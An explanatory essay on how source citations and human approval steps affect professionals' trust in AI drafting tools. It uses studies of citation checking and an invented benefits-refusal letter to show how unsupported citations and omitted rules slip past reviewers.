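# Sources, required approval and trust in AI drafting tools for professionals

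## AI drafting tools, and what it means to trust one

An AI drafting tool writes text that a professional will send, file or publish under their own name, such as a doctor's referral letter, a lawyer's brief, an official's decision or a researcher's literature summary. Most current tools run on large language models, which are programs that compose text by predicting which words should come next. Tools for professional work often include source citations and an approval step. A source citation is a link or reference from a statement in the draft to the document that supposedly supports it. An approval step stops the tool from continuing until a named person has accepted, edited or rejected the draft. Both features affect how much a professional trusts the tool, and they may also affect how trustworthy it is.

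### From request to approval

Caddy is a drafting tool that the British charity Citizens Advice developed with i.AI, a UK government team. While helping a client, an adviser types in a question. Caddy searches a short list of trusted sources, including the government website and the charity's own knowledge base, and drafts a response with links. According to Stanford Law School, a supervisor then reviews, edits and approves the draft. SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025) reports that supervisors see every draft before it reaches an adviser, and the developers' own page, *Introducing Caddy*, presents this review as the safeguard for accuracy.

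A language model on its own writes from what it learned in training, which may be out of date or wrong for the jurisdiction. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, which ties the draft to a particular body of rules. The system searches a chosen collection for passages and gives them to the model along with the request. DSIT's *Ask Ops chatbot*, an official UK record of a chatbot that answers civil servants' questions about HR policy, describes the steps. Staff ask a question in plain English. The software searches a vector database, which stores passages as lists of numbers so that passages on similar subjects lie close together, and returns the most relevant documents. A language model then condenses them into an answer.

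Nevada's employment agency is introducing a tool of this type for more consequential work, deciding appeals over unemployment benefits. Its collection holds the state's unemployment law and previous appeals, according to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) reports that the AI compares a transcript of the hearing with relevant cases and with state and federal law, then recommends a decision. An appeals referee checks the findings and the cited law before issuing the final decision. The state estimated that this made the process four times faster. However, disappointing accuracy prolonged the rollout, which was still under way in March 2026 according to Arab Times' *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* (2026).

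Some AI drafting tools give the model numbered passages and have it mark which passage each sentence draws on as it writes. Others write first and look for sources afterwards. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental website that used the second method. ChatGPT answered a question, then the site cut the answer to three sentences and sent it to a search engine. Participants assigned to see genuine citations were shown the top results. ChatGPT had not used those pages to write the answer, so there was no guarantee that they supported it. Supplying passages beforehand lowers that risk but doesn't remove it, because the model still generates both the text and the citations.

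Citation support, meaning that the cited document contains what the draft claims, is the property that matters to a reader. Mentions of research and web addresses are easy to mistake for it. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied real conversations with chatbots and found language invoking research, reports or experts in 31.9% of the answers they examined, but a web address in only 1.33%. They point out that even a web address only gives the reader a chance to check.

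### The benefits letter

In an invented case, a benefits officer has to answer a late claim for help with rent. She enters the case number, and an AI drafting tool searches the claimant's file and the rulebook, drafts a letter of refusal and holds it for her approval. The refusal rests on four factual statements, three of them with citations.

| Claim in the draft | Citation | What the officer would find |
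|---|---|---|
| The claimant moved in on 2 March | Tenancy agreement | The agreement gives that date |
| The claim arrived on 14 May | Date stamp on the form | The stamp shows that date |
| New claims must arrive within 30 days of the move | Regulation 12 | A real rule, in force, but about the time limit for reporting a change of address |
| The office sent a reminder on 20 March | None | No link to open; she would have to search the file |

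The draft also omits an exception elsewhere in the rulebook, which accepts a late claim from anyone who was in hospital while the time limit was running. The claimant's file contains a discharge letter for a stay from 10 March to 8 May, so the refusal is wrong.

The officer could find the bad citation in a minute or two by opening regulation 12. The time and effort a check takes is its verification cost, which is low here. Opening links would never expose the missing exception, because the draft neither mentions it nor links to it. The officer would have to know the rule already or go looking for it. Both faults are harder to spot than an invented source, such as the fictitious court decisions that lawyers submitted in the American case *Mata v. Avianca*. Anyone could have discovered that those decisions were fictitious by trying to look them up.

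Suppose the officer softens the opening paragraph and presses "approve". She may well feel that the decision was hers, and she could have stopped the letter, but she missed the error and the claimant has lost his rent support. Her sense of control, her actual control and her success in catching errors are separate, so an approval step can give her considerable control even when she misses an error.

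### Trust and its relatives

Research on trust in machines relies on two definitions. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as one party's willingness to be "vulnerable to the actions of another". The trusting party expects the other to do something that matters to them, and accepts the vulnerability whether or not they can monitor or control the other. Mayer and colleagues were writing about people at work. On their account, something must be at stake, and trust is the willingness to take a risk rather than the act of taking it. They also point out that people can cooperate without trust when outside controls leave them little to lose. An officer might use a drafting tool without trusting it in this sense, because she reads every line before anything goes out.

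Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, apply the concept of trust to machines such as autopilots and industrial controllers. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. For the officer, this is the attitude that the tool will help her in situations where it could fail her. The paper *Trust Us* combines the two definitions. People weigh this attitude against the risk they perceive, and the result is the willingness that Mayer and colleagues describe.

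A tool's trustworthiness is how far it deserves trust, whatever people feel about it. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, stress that engineers can build a safe and reliable system but cannot program trust into it, since people infer trustworthiness from limited cues that may have little to do with the system's real qualities. Some philosophers go further and hold that people can only rely on a machine, not trust it, because it has no good will to count on. Everett and colleagues treat that question as separate from how people behave, and cite a preprint in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon".

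Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the tool's output. Lee and See separate it from trust, which is an attitude, because other things also affect what people do, such as workload, self-confidence, lack of time and the effort of using the machine. An officer who thinks the tool is shoddy but has thirty letters due by five o'clock may sign them all, relying on it with hardly any trust. Her colleague may trust the tool but still write short letters by hand because that is quicker.

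Overreliance means accepting wrong output. Signing the refusal letter is overreliance, whatever the officer's attitude to the tool. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. They also describe the opposite failure, in which paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and undermined their potential benefits.

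Calibrated trust matches the tool's reliability. A change in either the tool or the user's trust can upset that match. If the vendor repairs the search so that it finds exceptions, the tool becomes more trustworthy, but an officer who has not heard about the repair will trust it no more than before. Good calibration also doesn't rule out overreliance in a single case. If 98 drafts in 100 are sound and the officer believes exactly that, her trust is well calibrated, but signing this particular letter unread is still a mistake.

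Trust in a drafting tool should also vary by task. Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for how far a person's trust distinguishes between a machine's functions. The tool that drafted the letter copies dates from a file accurately, but it matched one rule to the wrong claim and missed an exception. An officer with well-placed trust would skim the dates, check the regulation, and ask what the draft might have left out.

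### How studies measure trust

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask people about it. Ding and colleagues had participants rate each answer on a slider from 1 to 10, though they acknowledge that a single item is a crude measure. Longer questionnaires include statements such as "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity". Everett and colleagues note that such items cover both the system's perceived qualities and the person's attitude towards it, so the scores mix perceived trustworthiness with trust.

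Other studies measure what people do with the advice: whether they hand a task over, follow a recommendation, or revise their own judgement after seeing the machine's. For a drafting tool, the nearest equivalent is the share of drafts sent unchanged. Money Advice Trust's *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters* reports on two pilots in which AI drafted more than 500 letters summarising debt advice. Over 45% were ready to send without changes, and a further 47% needed at most two or three minutes of editing. These figures are useful for assessing workload but ambiguous as a measure of trust, because a high acceptance rate can come from good drafts, trusting readers or hurried ones, and the rate alone does not show how many faults went unnoticed.

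A third approach is to count checks. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, moving the mouse over a citation number counted as a check. This was a low threshold, since it displayed the web address but none of the page's contents. Participants checked 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, just under 10%, but 83 of the 197 people who saw citations, or 42%, checked at least once. Checking therefore looks rare when measured by answer and fairly common when measured by person. Biswas and Lin looked at what users typed next. Of 368,644 replies to answers that could be checked, 28.7% asked for support or disputed the answer. Their records do not include clicks on sources, so a user who opened a link, read the page and was satisfied would count as having accepted the answer.

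These measures can disagree even when none of them is faulty. Everett and colleagues report mismatches in both directions. People say they trust a system but then do not use it, perhaps because the technology makes them anxious or the risk seems high. Conversely, a cross-cultural preprint found that people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but changed their judgements about as much after advice from either. If the officer rates the tool 4 out of 10, opens one link and approves the refusal unchanged, a questionnaire shows low trust, a log of her clicks shows a little checking, and the acceptance rate shows full reliance.

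### Trust as checking less

Treating checks as a sign of distrust has a background in moral philosophy. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier described trust as accepted vulnerability. A person who trusts others lets them look after something she cares about and gives them some discretion in how to do it. That discretion exposes her to harm she has not yet noticed. In the benefits letter, the tool comes closest to having discretion when it selects rules, and the missing hospital exception is a harm of this kind. Baier also distinguished trust from reliance, writing that "we can still rely where we no longer trust". For example, a shopper who has learned of poisoned food on the shelves may have no choice but to keep buying from the same shop.

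Later writers developed this idea into an account called "trust as anti-monitoring". The intuition, as Ferrario and Loi (2022) state it in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, is that if X trusts Y, X is willing to rely on Y with little or no supervision. They illustrate it with four physicians using a medical AI. One has trained with the system, knows its error patterns and monitors it very little. Another believes it is useful but keeps checking for obvious mistakes. An enthusiast hardly checks at all, because of what colleagues say or because the interface is pleasant. A sceptic, new to the tool, checks everything. The trained physician and the enthusiast check about equally little, but only the trained physician has good grounds for doing so.

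Less checking is therefore weak evidence of trust and no evidence that the trust is sound. Ferrario and Loi themselves note that people may skip monitoring simply because they lack time. According to *Baier's Hume*, Baier thought trust could go wrong when people constantly test the person they trust, and also when they refuse to test at all for fear of giving offence.

Source citations exist so that readers can check claims, but if trusting a tool means monitoring it less, citations may lead people to check less. Ding and colleagues expected that the opportunity to check would raise trust, whether or not anyone took it, and citations did raise trust ratings in their experiment. Approval steps raise a similar concern. Junggab Son, a computer scientist who reviewed contract and security documents for the Nevada system, told The Nevada Independent that human reviewers could place too much trust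 in the AI's decision.

Whether a drop in checking is a problem depends on its cause. An officer who opens every link for two months, finds nearly all of them sound and then samples one in ten has evidence about the tool's reliability, at least for its citations. If she stops checking because the rows of links look reassuring, she signs regulation 12 without that evidence.

Ferrario and Loi's solution is to consider patients' trust instead of the user's. They argue that using an explanation to test an AI's output is a form of monitoring, so it cannot amount to the user trusting the AI. It can, however, make the human and the AI more reliable as a pair, and so give patients a reason to trust the pair. The public's trust then depends on users who do not trust the tool completely. The argument concerns explanations of a model's output, but it also applies to source citations, because a link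 protects the claimant only when somebody opens it.

The first question is whether source citations and approval steps raise trust in drafting tools. The second is whether any trust they add is deserved, either by the tool or by the tool together with the person using it. The third is whether professionals trust a tool that shows its sources and waits for approval because of a preference found in research on AI more generally. People tend to prefer assistive AI, which advises or drafts while a human decides, to autonomous AI, which decides or acts without a human decision in each case.

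## Why a draft with sources is believed

The benefits officer who sees "regulation 12" after a sentence may believe that sentence a little more, even before she opens the regulation. One explanation is that the citation looks like an endorsement. Psychologists use the term social proof for people's tendency to be guided by what others do or approve of. Ding and colleagues apply the idea to chatbots, treating a citation as a sign that someone outside the system supports the answer. In the officer's case, that person is the regulation's author, who was writing about changes of address and not about this claimant's deadline.

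A citation also gives readers a way to check a claim. When a colleague cites a source, this is a fair reason to trust the claim, because a person who gives a false reference risks being caught. A language model has no reputation to lose, but readers may still trust its answer because it can be checked, without checking it.

Finally, citations look like careful work. Footnotes are some evidence of diligence when a human author has spent time looking up the references, but software can add them in seconds. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, call the result a "veneer of rigor". *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of clinical question answering, similarly notes that readers often equate citations with proof, so their mere presence can create a false sense of validation.

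Experiments that compare answers with and without citations cannot separate these explanations, although some of their results fit one better than another.

### Zero, one or five citations

Ding and colleagues collected data on 13 March 2024 from 303 people on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own, read the answers and rated their trust in each from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see zero, one or five citations, which were either valid or random. Valid citations came from a web search on the answer, while random ones were web addresses retrieved for earlier participants' questions. Both kinds appeared as bare numbers after the text.

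| Citations shown | Answers rated | Mean trust (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,064 | 7.73 |
| One | 959 | 8.10 |
| Five | 1,017 | 8.17 |

The groups shown one or five citations both gave significantly higher ratings than the group shown none. The difference between one and five was well within chance, though the researchers had expected five to do better. They suggest that a single citation may be enough to reassure people. The result fits better with the idea that people notice whether an answer has any sources than with social proof, which implies that five endorsements should count for more than one.

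After adjusting for age, education, politics and other characteristics, Ding and colleagues estimated that citations raised trust by 0.39 points and that random citations scored 0.27 points below valid ones. They also write in their abstract that the increase in trust held "even when the citations were random", but the evidence for this is thin. The two estimates put random citations about 0.13 points above no citations, and the paper reports no test of that difference. A rough calculation from the published figures gives the difference a standard error of about 0.11, so it could easily be due to chance.

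The paper's one direct comparison includes only answers whose random citations somebody checked. Trust in those answers averaged 7.55, against 7.73 for answers with no citations, and the difference was not significant. But people tended to check answers they trusted less, so the comparison selects for the least trusted answers in the random group. It suggests that a random citation does not increase trust once someone has checked it. The effect of random citations on people who don't check them remains unclear.

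Even the gap between valid and random citations is puzzling, because most people could not have known that their citations were random. Participants checked fewer than one cited answer in ten, and those shown random citations checked less than the others. The gap may partly reflect chance differences between the 87 people who saw random citations and the 110 who saw valid ones. The analysis makes such differences look more reliable than they are, because it treats 3,040 ratings as independent when each person supplied about ten.

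### Checking and distrust

People who checked a citation tended to rate the answer lower. Ding and colleagues read this as support for the theory that people monitor less when they trust more. But this is only a correlation. An odd-looking web address could itself lower the rating, or a difficult question could lead people both to doubt the answer and to check the citation.

Of the 101 people who saw five citations, 59 checked at least once, compared with 24 of the 96 who saw one. More citations may make people more curious, but a cursor is also more likely to land on one of five numbers by accident. When participants checked a random citation, their trust in the next few answers did not fall. Either they did not recognise that the address was irrelevant, or they treated it as a fault in that answer rather than in the tool.

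The experiment also differs from professional work. Participants received two dollars for a session that typically took 17 minutes, and a wrong answer had no consequences for them, so their ratings are closer to a measure of how believable an answer seemed than of trust in Mayer and colleagues' sense. Even the valid links did not necessarily support the answer, so the experiment compared links on the right subject with links on the wrong one. Professionals face subtler faults, like the citation of regulation 12.

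### Broken links and irrelevant pages

Li and Aral ran a larger experiment in March and April 2024 with 4,927 American adults. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. Participants read answers from Google's AI search to nine fixed questions, such as whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. The text was the same for everyone, but 785 people saw it with clickable references and 814 without. Each person rated the answers for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a seven-point trust score.

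References raised that score by 0.09 points, or about 1.5% of the scale's range, compared with roughly 4% in Ding and colleagues' experiment. The increase was statistically significant for only three of the nine questions, and it was larger among people without a college degree and people outside the technology industry. Professionals with degrees may therefore respond less strongly to seeing references than the average participant did.

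To test the effect of bad references, Li and Aral replaced one reference with a broken or irrelevant link in some of the answers each person saw. Trust fell by 0.02 points, which was not significant. Participants showed no sign of noticing a bad link even on their first question, where they spent the most time. This is better evidence than Ding and colleagues' random citations, because it compares each person's ratings of answers with and without a bad reference. It doesn't show that people trust a wholly bogus list as much as a sound one, since the researchers replaced only one reference in each altered answer. But one bad citation among good ones is the more realistic case for a drafting tool, and it is the case the officer faces.

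For *Search Arena* (2025), Miroyan, Wu and colleagues built a website where people put a question to two anonymous AI systems with web search and voted for the better answer. In more than 12,000 votes, people tended to prefer answers with more citations. For about 800 conversations, the researchers had a language model judge whether each linked page supported the claim beside it. Supporting citations were associated with winning votes (a coefficient of 0.285), but irrelevant citations were associated with them almost as strongly (0.273).

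These votes don't necessarily contradict the finding that five citations do no better than one, because the settings differ. Ding and colleagues added citations to answers that ChatGPT had already written, so the number of citations did not affect the content. On the voting site, an answer with more citations may also have drawn on more pages and contained more useful material. Longer answers also won more often. Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as purely correlational, and voting for an answer is not the same as trusting it.

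Experts appear less impressed by the number of citations. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 comparisons in which 102 researchers with access to the cited papers chose between AI answers to scientific questions. The researchers preferred answers that drew on a wider spread of sources, but an answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to be chosen. In a smaller set of 169 comparisons, annotators with PhD-level training marked down answers whose in-text citations did not match the reference list. Readers can spot such mismatches without opening the cited papers, so this finding is not evidence that experts notice when a citation fails to support a claim.

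### How often people look

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to use nine chat systems, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and judge the accuracy of their answers. ChatGPT's references had the highest rates of hovering (about 22%) and clicking (about 12%). Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems whose references the researchers had rated poorly.

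The low rates are more striking because the students had been told to assess accuracy. However, the sample is tiny, the systems date from July 2025, and students might feel able to judge answers to some of the questions unaided, such as why leaves change colour. A student who already knows the answer has little reason to open a link, so in such cases high satisfaction with little clicking need not mean misplaced trust.

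In Li and Aral's experiment, people shown references spent about six seconds longer on each page and made a third of a click more on average, but the extra attention did not help them notice the bad links.

In the real conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, users questioned an answer 28.7% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five replies to checkable answers, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. This sceptical group included 14.0% of conversations about technical help, but only 5.2% of those that began with a writing request. The overall rate may therefore overstate how often people question drafts. However, these were mostly people using general chatbots, and some writing requests, such as one for a birthday poem, give the user little to check.

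Biswas and Lin's results also suggest that seeing a source does not necessarily stop people from questioning an answer. After an answer containing a web address, the odds that a user would ask for support instead of carrying on were 1.73 times as high as after other answers, and the odds of a dispute were 1.86 times as high. The links may not have caused these reactions, because contested subjects may lead to both links and arguments, and very few of the answers contained an address.

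Professionals often use a tool that their employer or another organisation provides, and the organisation's name may add to the endorsement that a citation seems to give. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research relevant to such systems, including customer service chatbots, medical assistants and tools that answer employees' questions. It distinguishes reliance from scepticism, which is recognising that an answer may need checking, and verification, which is checking it against another source. A person can be sceptical without checking the answer. Hovering over a link is at most an attempt at verification, and even a person who does check may miss the error.

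All 18 studies in Blanchard and colleagues' summary table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine scepticism. Most researchers therefore see only the final decision and have to infer whether the person had doubts or looked anything up. Field studies of organisations' own AI advisers are rare. Blanchard and colleagues add that an organisation that promotes its tool as reliable or already vetted invites users to treat the output as checked. They consider the effect of a branded interface understudied, so it is not yet known how much an official logo adds to users' trust in a draft with citations.

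### What professionals do

Few studies have directly measured whether professionals open the sources. *Verifiable by Construction* notes that clinicians may not have time to compare an AI answer with the documents it cites. That is a reason to expect little checking, but it doesn't show how much they actually do.

*Physicians’ use of a digital tool with information views* provides the closest count. In the study, doctors used a program to review complex patient records and write a summary. Across 87 reviews, they opened 252 links to clinical notes, an average of 2.9 per review. The average was 5.8 for one case, 2.0 for another and 0.9 for the third, so the amount of checking depended heavily on the patient. The doctors also spent much of their time reading the clinical notes directly, which a count of links would miss. They had to gather information because they were writing their own summaries,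 but a doctor approving a finished draft can skip that work.

Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026), in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, tested a design closer to a drafting tool. Clicking any sentence in an AI summary of a patient's record opened the original note at the matching line. The 46 participants, who ranged from medical students to senior doctors, found it easy to use, with an average usability score of 86 out of 100. One said that seeing the exact line "makes it much easier to trust the summary". Participants could choose which statements to inspect, but the paper doesn't report how many they inspected. The patient records were synthetic, and the paper lists Abstractive Health, a company in the field, among its affiliations.

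The design also shows how a link can appear more authoritative than it is. Software chose each matching line by using a language model to find the sentence in the note closest in meaning to the text of the summary. This helps find the right passage but doesn't prove that the passage supports the summary, because a sentence that rules out a diagnosis can closely resemble one that confirms it. Doctors will usually see the difference if they read the line, but the highlighting may reassure some of them enough that they don't.

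Low click rates also occur outside AI tools. *When patrons “click” with the library’s literature searches* tracked clicks on links in literature searches that a library prepared for its users. They clicked on 1,078 of 10,381 links to scholarly works, or about 10%. They clicked on 38% of the links to UpToDate, a quick clinical reference, though there were only 88 of these. People seem more willing to open a source when they expect a fast answer from it. However, someone given a list of search results may reasonably open only the few that look useful, whereas a citation in a draft supports a statement that the professional is about to sign.

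### If trust rises whatever the source is worth

A rise in trust can be justified. Li and Aral found that people trusted the same text slightly less when they believed AI had written it, so citations could correct undue suspicion of a good tool. But citations may raise trust in a bad tool just as much. Suppose that 95% of one tool's citations support its claims and 70% of another's do. If users respond only to the presence of citations, their trust in both tools will rise equally, even though the first deserves more.

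As AI tools cite better-known journals, their citations look more convincing, whether or not the articles support the claims beside them. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,979 references that OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, gave in response to 150 prompts. None were confirmed as fabricated, and most were recent and from high-impact sources. That is an improvement on invented court cases, but the study did not test whether the references supported the tool's claims. With an average of 33 references per prompt, few clinicians would have time to check.

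Developers could unintentionally make the problem worse. They often train and rank language models using choices between pairs of answers, made by people or by another AI model standing in for them. Hou and colleagues tested four AI judges that could not open the cited papers. An answer with a one-standard-deviation advantage in the spread of its sources was 5.2 to 7.5 percentage points more likely to win with these judges, compared with 1.8 points with human researchers. Training a model on such choices rewards citations that look good, without penalising sources that fail to support the claim.

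An organisation cannot judge a tool's citations by its staff's confidence in them. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, physicians rated AI answers to complex medical dilemmas, and their satisfaction did not correlate with objective measures of citation quality. The paper warns against relying on physicians as gatekeepers for such tools. Someone has to sample drafts, open the sources and record how many support the statements they are cited for.

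Citations may also affect which statements in a draft a professional doubts. This is a conjecture, because the experiments measured trust in whole answers. In the refusal letter, the date of the reminder is the only factual statement without a citation, so it looks like the weakest. A conscientious officer with two minutes to check the letter might spend them searching the file for that reminder and not open regulation 12.

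## When sources help a professional find errors

If the benefits officer doubts that new claims must arrive within 30 days, an AI drafting tool can support the statement by explaining the rule or by citing regulation 12. It might explain that a short limit lets the office check tenancies while the records are fresh. That gives a reason why the answer is right, but it comes from the same model as the answer, and a model can write a fluent explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. A source lets the reader test the answer, because somebody else wrote the source and it may contradict the draft.

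An explanation also may not describe how the model reached its answer, as Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They watched 16 people use ChatGPT, and many took its explanations as fairly faithful accounts of how it worked.

### Right answers, wrong answers

Kim and colleagues then compared the effects of explanations and sources in an experiment they registered in advance. In August 2024, 308 American adults answered hard questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They had help from a fictitious AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Each of Theta's answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither, and each person saw every combination once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

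| What came with the answer | People who followed a right answer | People who followed a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to follow Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to follow right answers and less likely to follow wrong ones. (Wrong answers did well even without support because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.)

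The last row is the closest to a drafting tool, because a draft usually contains both an explanation and links to sources. People who saw both followed wrong answers almost as often as people who saw only the answer. The sources still helped, since people who saw an explanation without them followed wrong answers about six percentage points more often, but the explanation cancelled most of that benefit.

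Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. The one for Brazil, for example, answered "yes", then put the country's population at about 213 million out of 430 million. People followed these three explanations 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the consistent wrong ones. The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so differences between the questions may account for part of the gap. A reader can catch a contradiction without opening any sources, but the refusal letter's account of regulation 12 is wrong and doesn't contradict itself.

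People opened a source in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. When Theta was wrong, most people gave the wrong answer even after opening a source, but they were right more often (37.0% of the time) than people who didn't open the links (24.2%) or had no links (19.5%). The links may not explain the whole difference, because careful people may be more likely to open them.

Sources also made people more confident. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources raised average confidence in the final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, although more than two thirds of these people were following Theta's mistake. The sources were all real and relevant, and they tended to be accurate. Kim and colleagues warn that bad sources might do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy.

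### Full text, passages or a second AI

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied people whose only task was to check an AI's work. The AI had extracted details from three news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. The researchers replaced about 30% of the details with plausible errors and asked 162 Americans to mark each one correct or incorrect. One group of 54 had the full article, another had the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and the last had an explanation from a second AI.

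| Support | Seconds per judgement | Judgements that were right | Answers accepted | Trust in the first AI (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 4.1 |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 4.3 |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 5.4 |

Passages saved 0.62 standard deviations of time compared with the full article, and AI explanations saved 0.98. The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but they made different mistakes. People with AI explanations were much worse at spotting wrong answers, by 1.18 standard deviations compared with the full article and 1.78 compared with passages. Researchers conventionally call an effect above 0.8 large.

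By a rough calculation from the published averages, people caught about 74% of the errors with the full article, 81% with passages and 41% with an AI explanation. But people who used passages also rejected about 16% of the right answers, compared with 9% for the full article and 2% for explanations. Doubting a sound statement wastes a few minutes of the benefits officer's time, while missing a bad one may leave the claimant without his rent support.

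The group that missed the most errors also had the most trust in the first AI, whose work they were supposed to be checking. That group did not rate its explanations as more trustworthy than the other groups rated their articles or passages.

The study's design put explanations at a disadvantage. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not, but they had prompted that AI to justify the answer. It sometimes objected anyway. An AI told to look for faults might help people more. The study also left out articles for which people had not opened the support, so it measures how well people check once they look. The participants were members of the public reading short articles, and Irons and colleagues suggest that professional data curators may be less inclined to accept an AI's explanation.

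Passages worked best for simple facts. When the answer was a list or a summary, people with the full article were more accurate than people with explanations, by 0.57 standard deviations. They also scored higher than people with passages, though that difference could be due to chance. A paragraph is enough to confirm a location but may leave out some of the information needed to check a summary.

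### Source icons and red marks

Sources that readers can't open seem to have very little effect on how they judge an answer. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some saw source icons under the answer, others saw a label or percentage for the AI's confidence, and a control group saw only the answer. The type of indicator accounted for about 0.2% of the variation in how accurate people thought the answer was, and no two designs differed reliably. On a five-point scale, people rated wrong answers 3.63 on average and right ones 3.78. Once they learned whether the answer was right, the indicators no longer affected their trust.

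Participants saw only a picture and could not open the sources, so the experiment tested just the effect of seeing them. Its near-zero effects are compatible with the larger benefit Kim and colleagues found when people could open the sources.

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger effects for statements about data, where the source is a calculation. If a chatbot writes that 45% of an online shop's traffic from customers aged 45 to 70 comes through email, the citation opens a panel listing which visits the software selected and what it counted. In two experiments, each with 90 people who did work related to data analysis, one group saw these panels, another saw the program code and a third saw only the statements. Each person rated the accuracy of ten statements from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate).

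In the second experiment, four of the ten statements were wrong. With no support, people rated the wrong statements 1.63 on average, so they mostly believed them. The average was 0.03 with code, close to undecided, and −2.17 with citations. But for the group with citations, the interface also marked every wrong statement in red, along with the step in the panel that didn't fit, while the group with code had no such marks. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the citations from that of the red marks, which were always right.

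In the first experiment, which used no red marks, citations and code did about equally well, at 2.55 and 2.44, compared with 0.93 with no support. However, all ten statements were true, so any feature that made people more likely to believe what they read would have looked like an improvement. Neither experiment tests whether an unmarked citation helps people notice an error.

### Four ways a citation can fail

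The refusal letter can contain four kinds of error, and what the officer finds when she opens a link depends on which kind the draft contains.

| Fault | How it would look in the letter | What she finds if she opens the links |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | The draft cites a "regulation 12B" that nobody ever made | No such regulation |
| The source exists but does not support the claim | The draft cites regulation 12 for the time limit on new claims | A time limit for reporting a change of address |
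| The source supports the claim but is out of date or does not apply | The draft cites a rule that did set a 30-day limit, until an amendment extended it | The 30-day limit, perhaps with no sign of the amendment |
| The sources are sound but the draft omits something decisive | Every statement has good support, but the hospital exception is missing | Support for every statement |

The letter as the tool wrote it has two of these faults: regulation 12 does not support the claim, and the exception is missing.

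Software can find most invented sources without human help. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested web addresses cited by ten AI systems. Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of the addresses did not work and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of web pages, so they had probably never existed. The researchers then gave three models a tool for testing links and let them correct their own answers, which cut dead links to under 1%.

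A real source that does not support the claim is harder to catch, because somebody has to read it. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), an American public defender describes this problem with the AI tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis, two large legal databases. A lawyer might ask whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity and get an answer that the state's courts are split, with a case cited in support. The case exists, but when the lawyer reads it, it doesn't support the answer. Checking regulation 12 takes a minute or two, but a court judgment can run to many pages.

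Reading a source may not be enough to reveal that it is outdated or does not apply. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a legal claim is reliable only if the cited authority is real and supports the claim for the relevant jurisdiction, date and stage of the proceedings.

In *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a short letter from 1980 which reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients given narcotics. Other works have cited it more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids are not addictive. According to a 2017 analysis, fewer than 20% of those citations mentioned that the letter was about hospital patients and not people taking the drugs at home. Anyone who opened the letter would have found a sentence much like the claim. They would have caught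 the error only if they noticed that the sentence was about hospital patients.

### The missing exception

The officer cannot find the missing hospital exception by checking citations, even if the tool fixes every other error. Suppose it cites the current version of the correct regulation and adds a link to the reminder. She could open all four links, confirm that they support every sentence in the letter, and still refuse a claim she should have accepted. If she resembles the people in Kim and colleagues' experiment, the links may also make her more confident in that decision.

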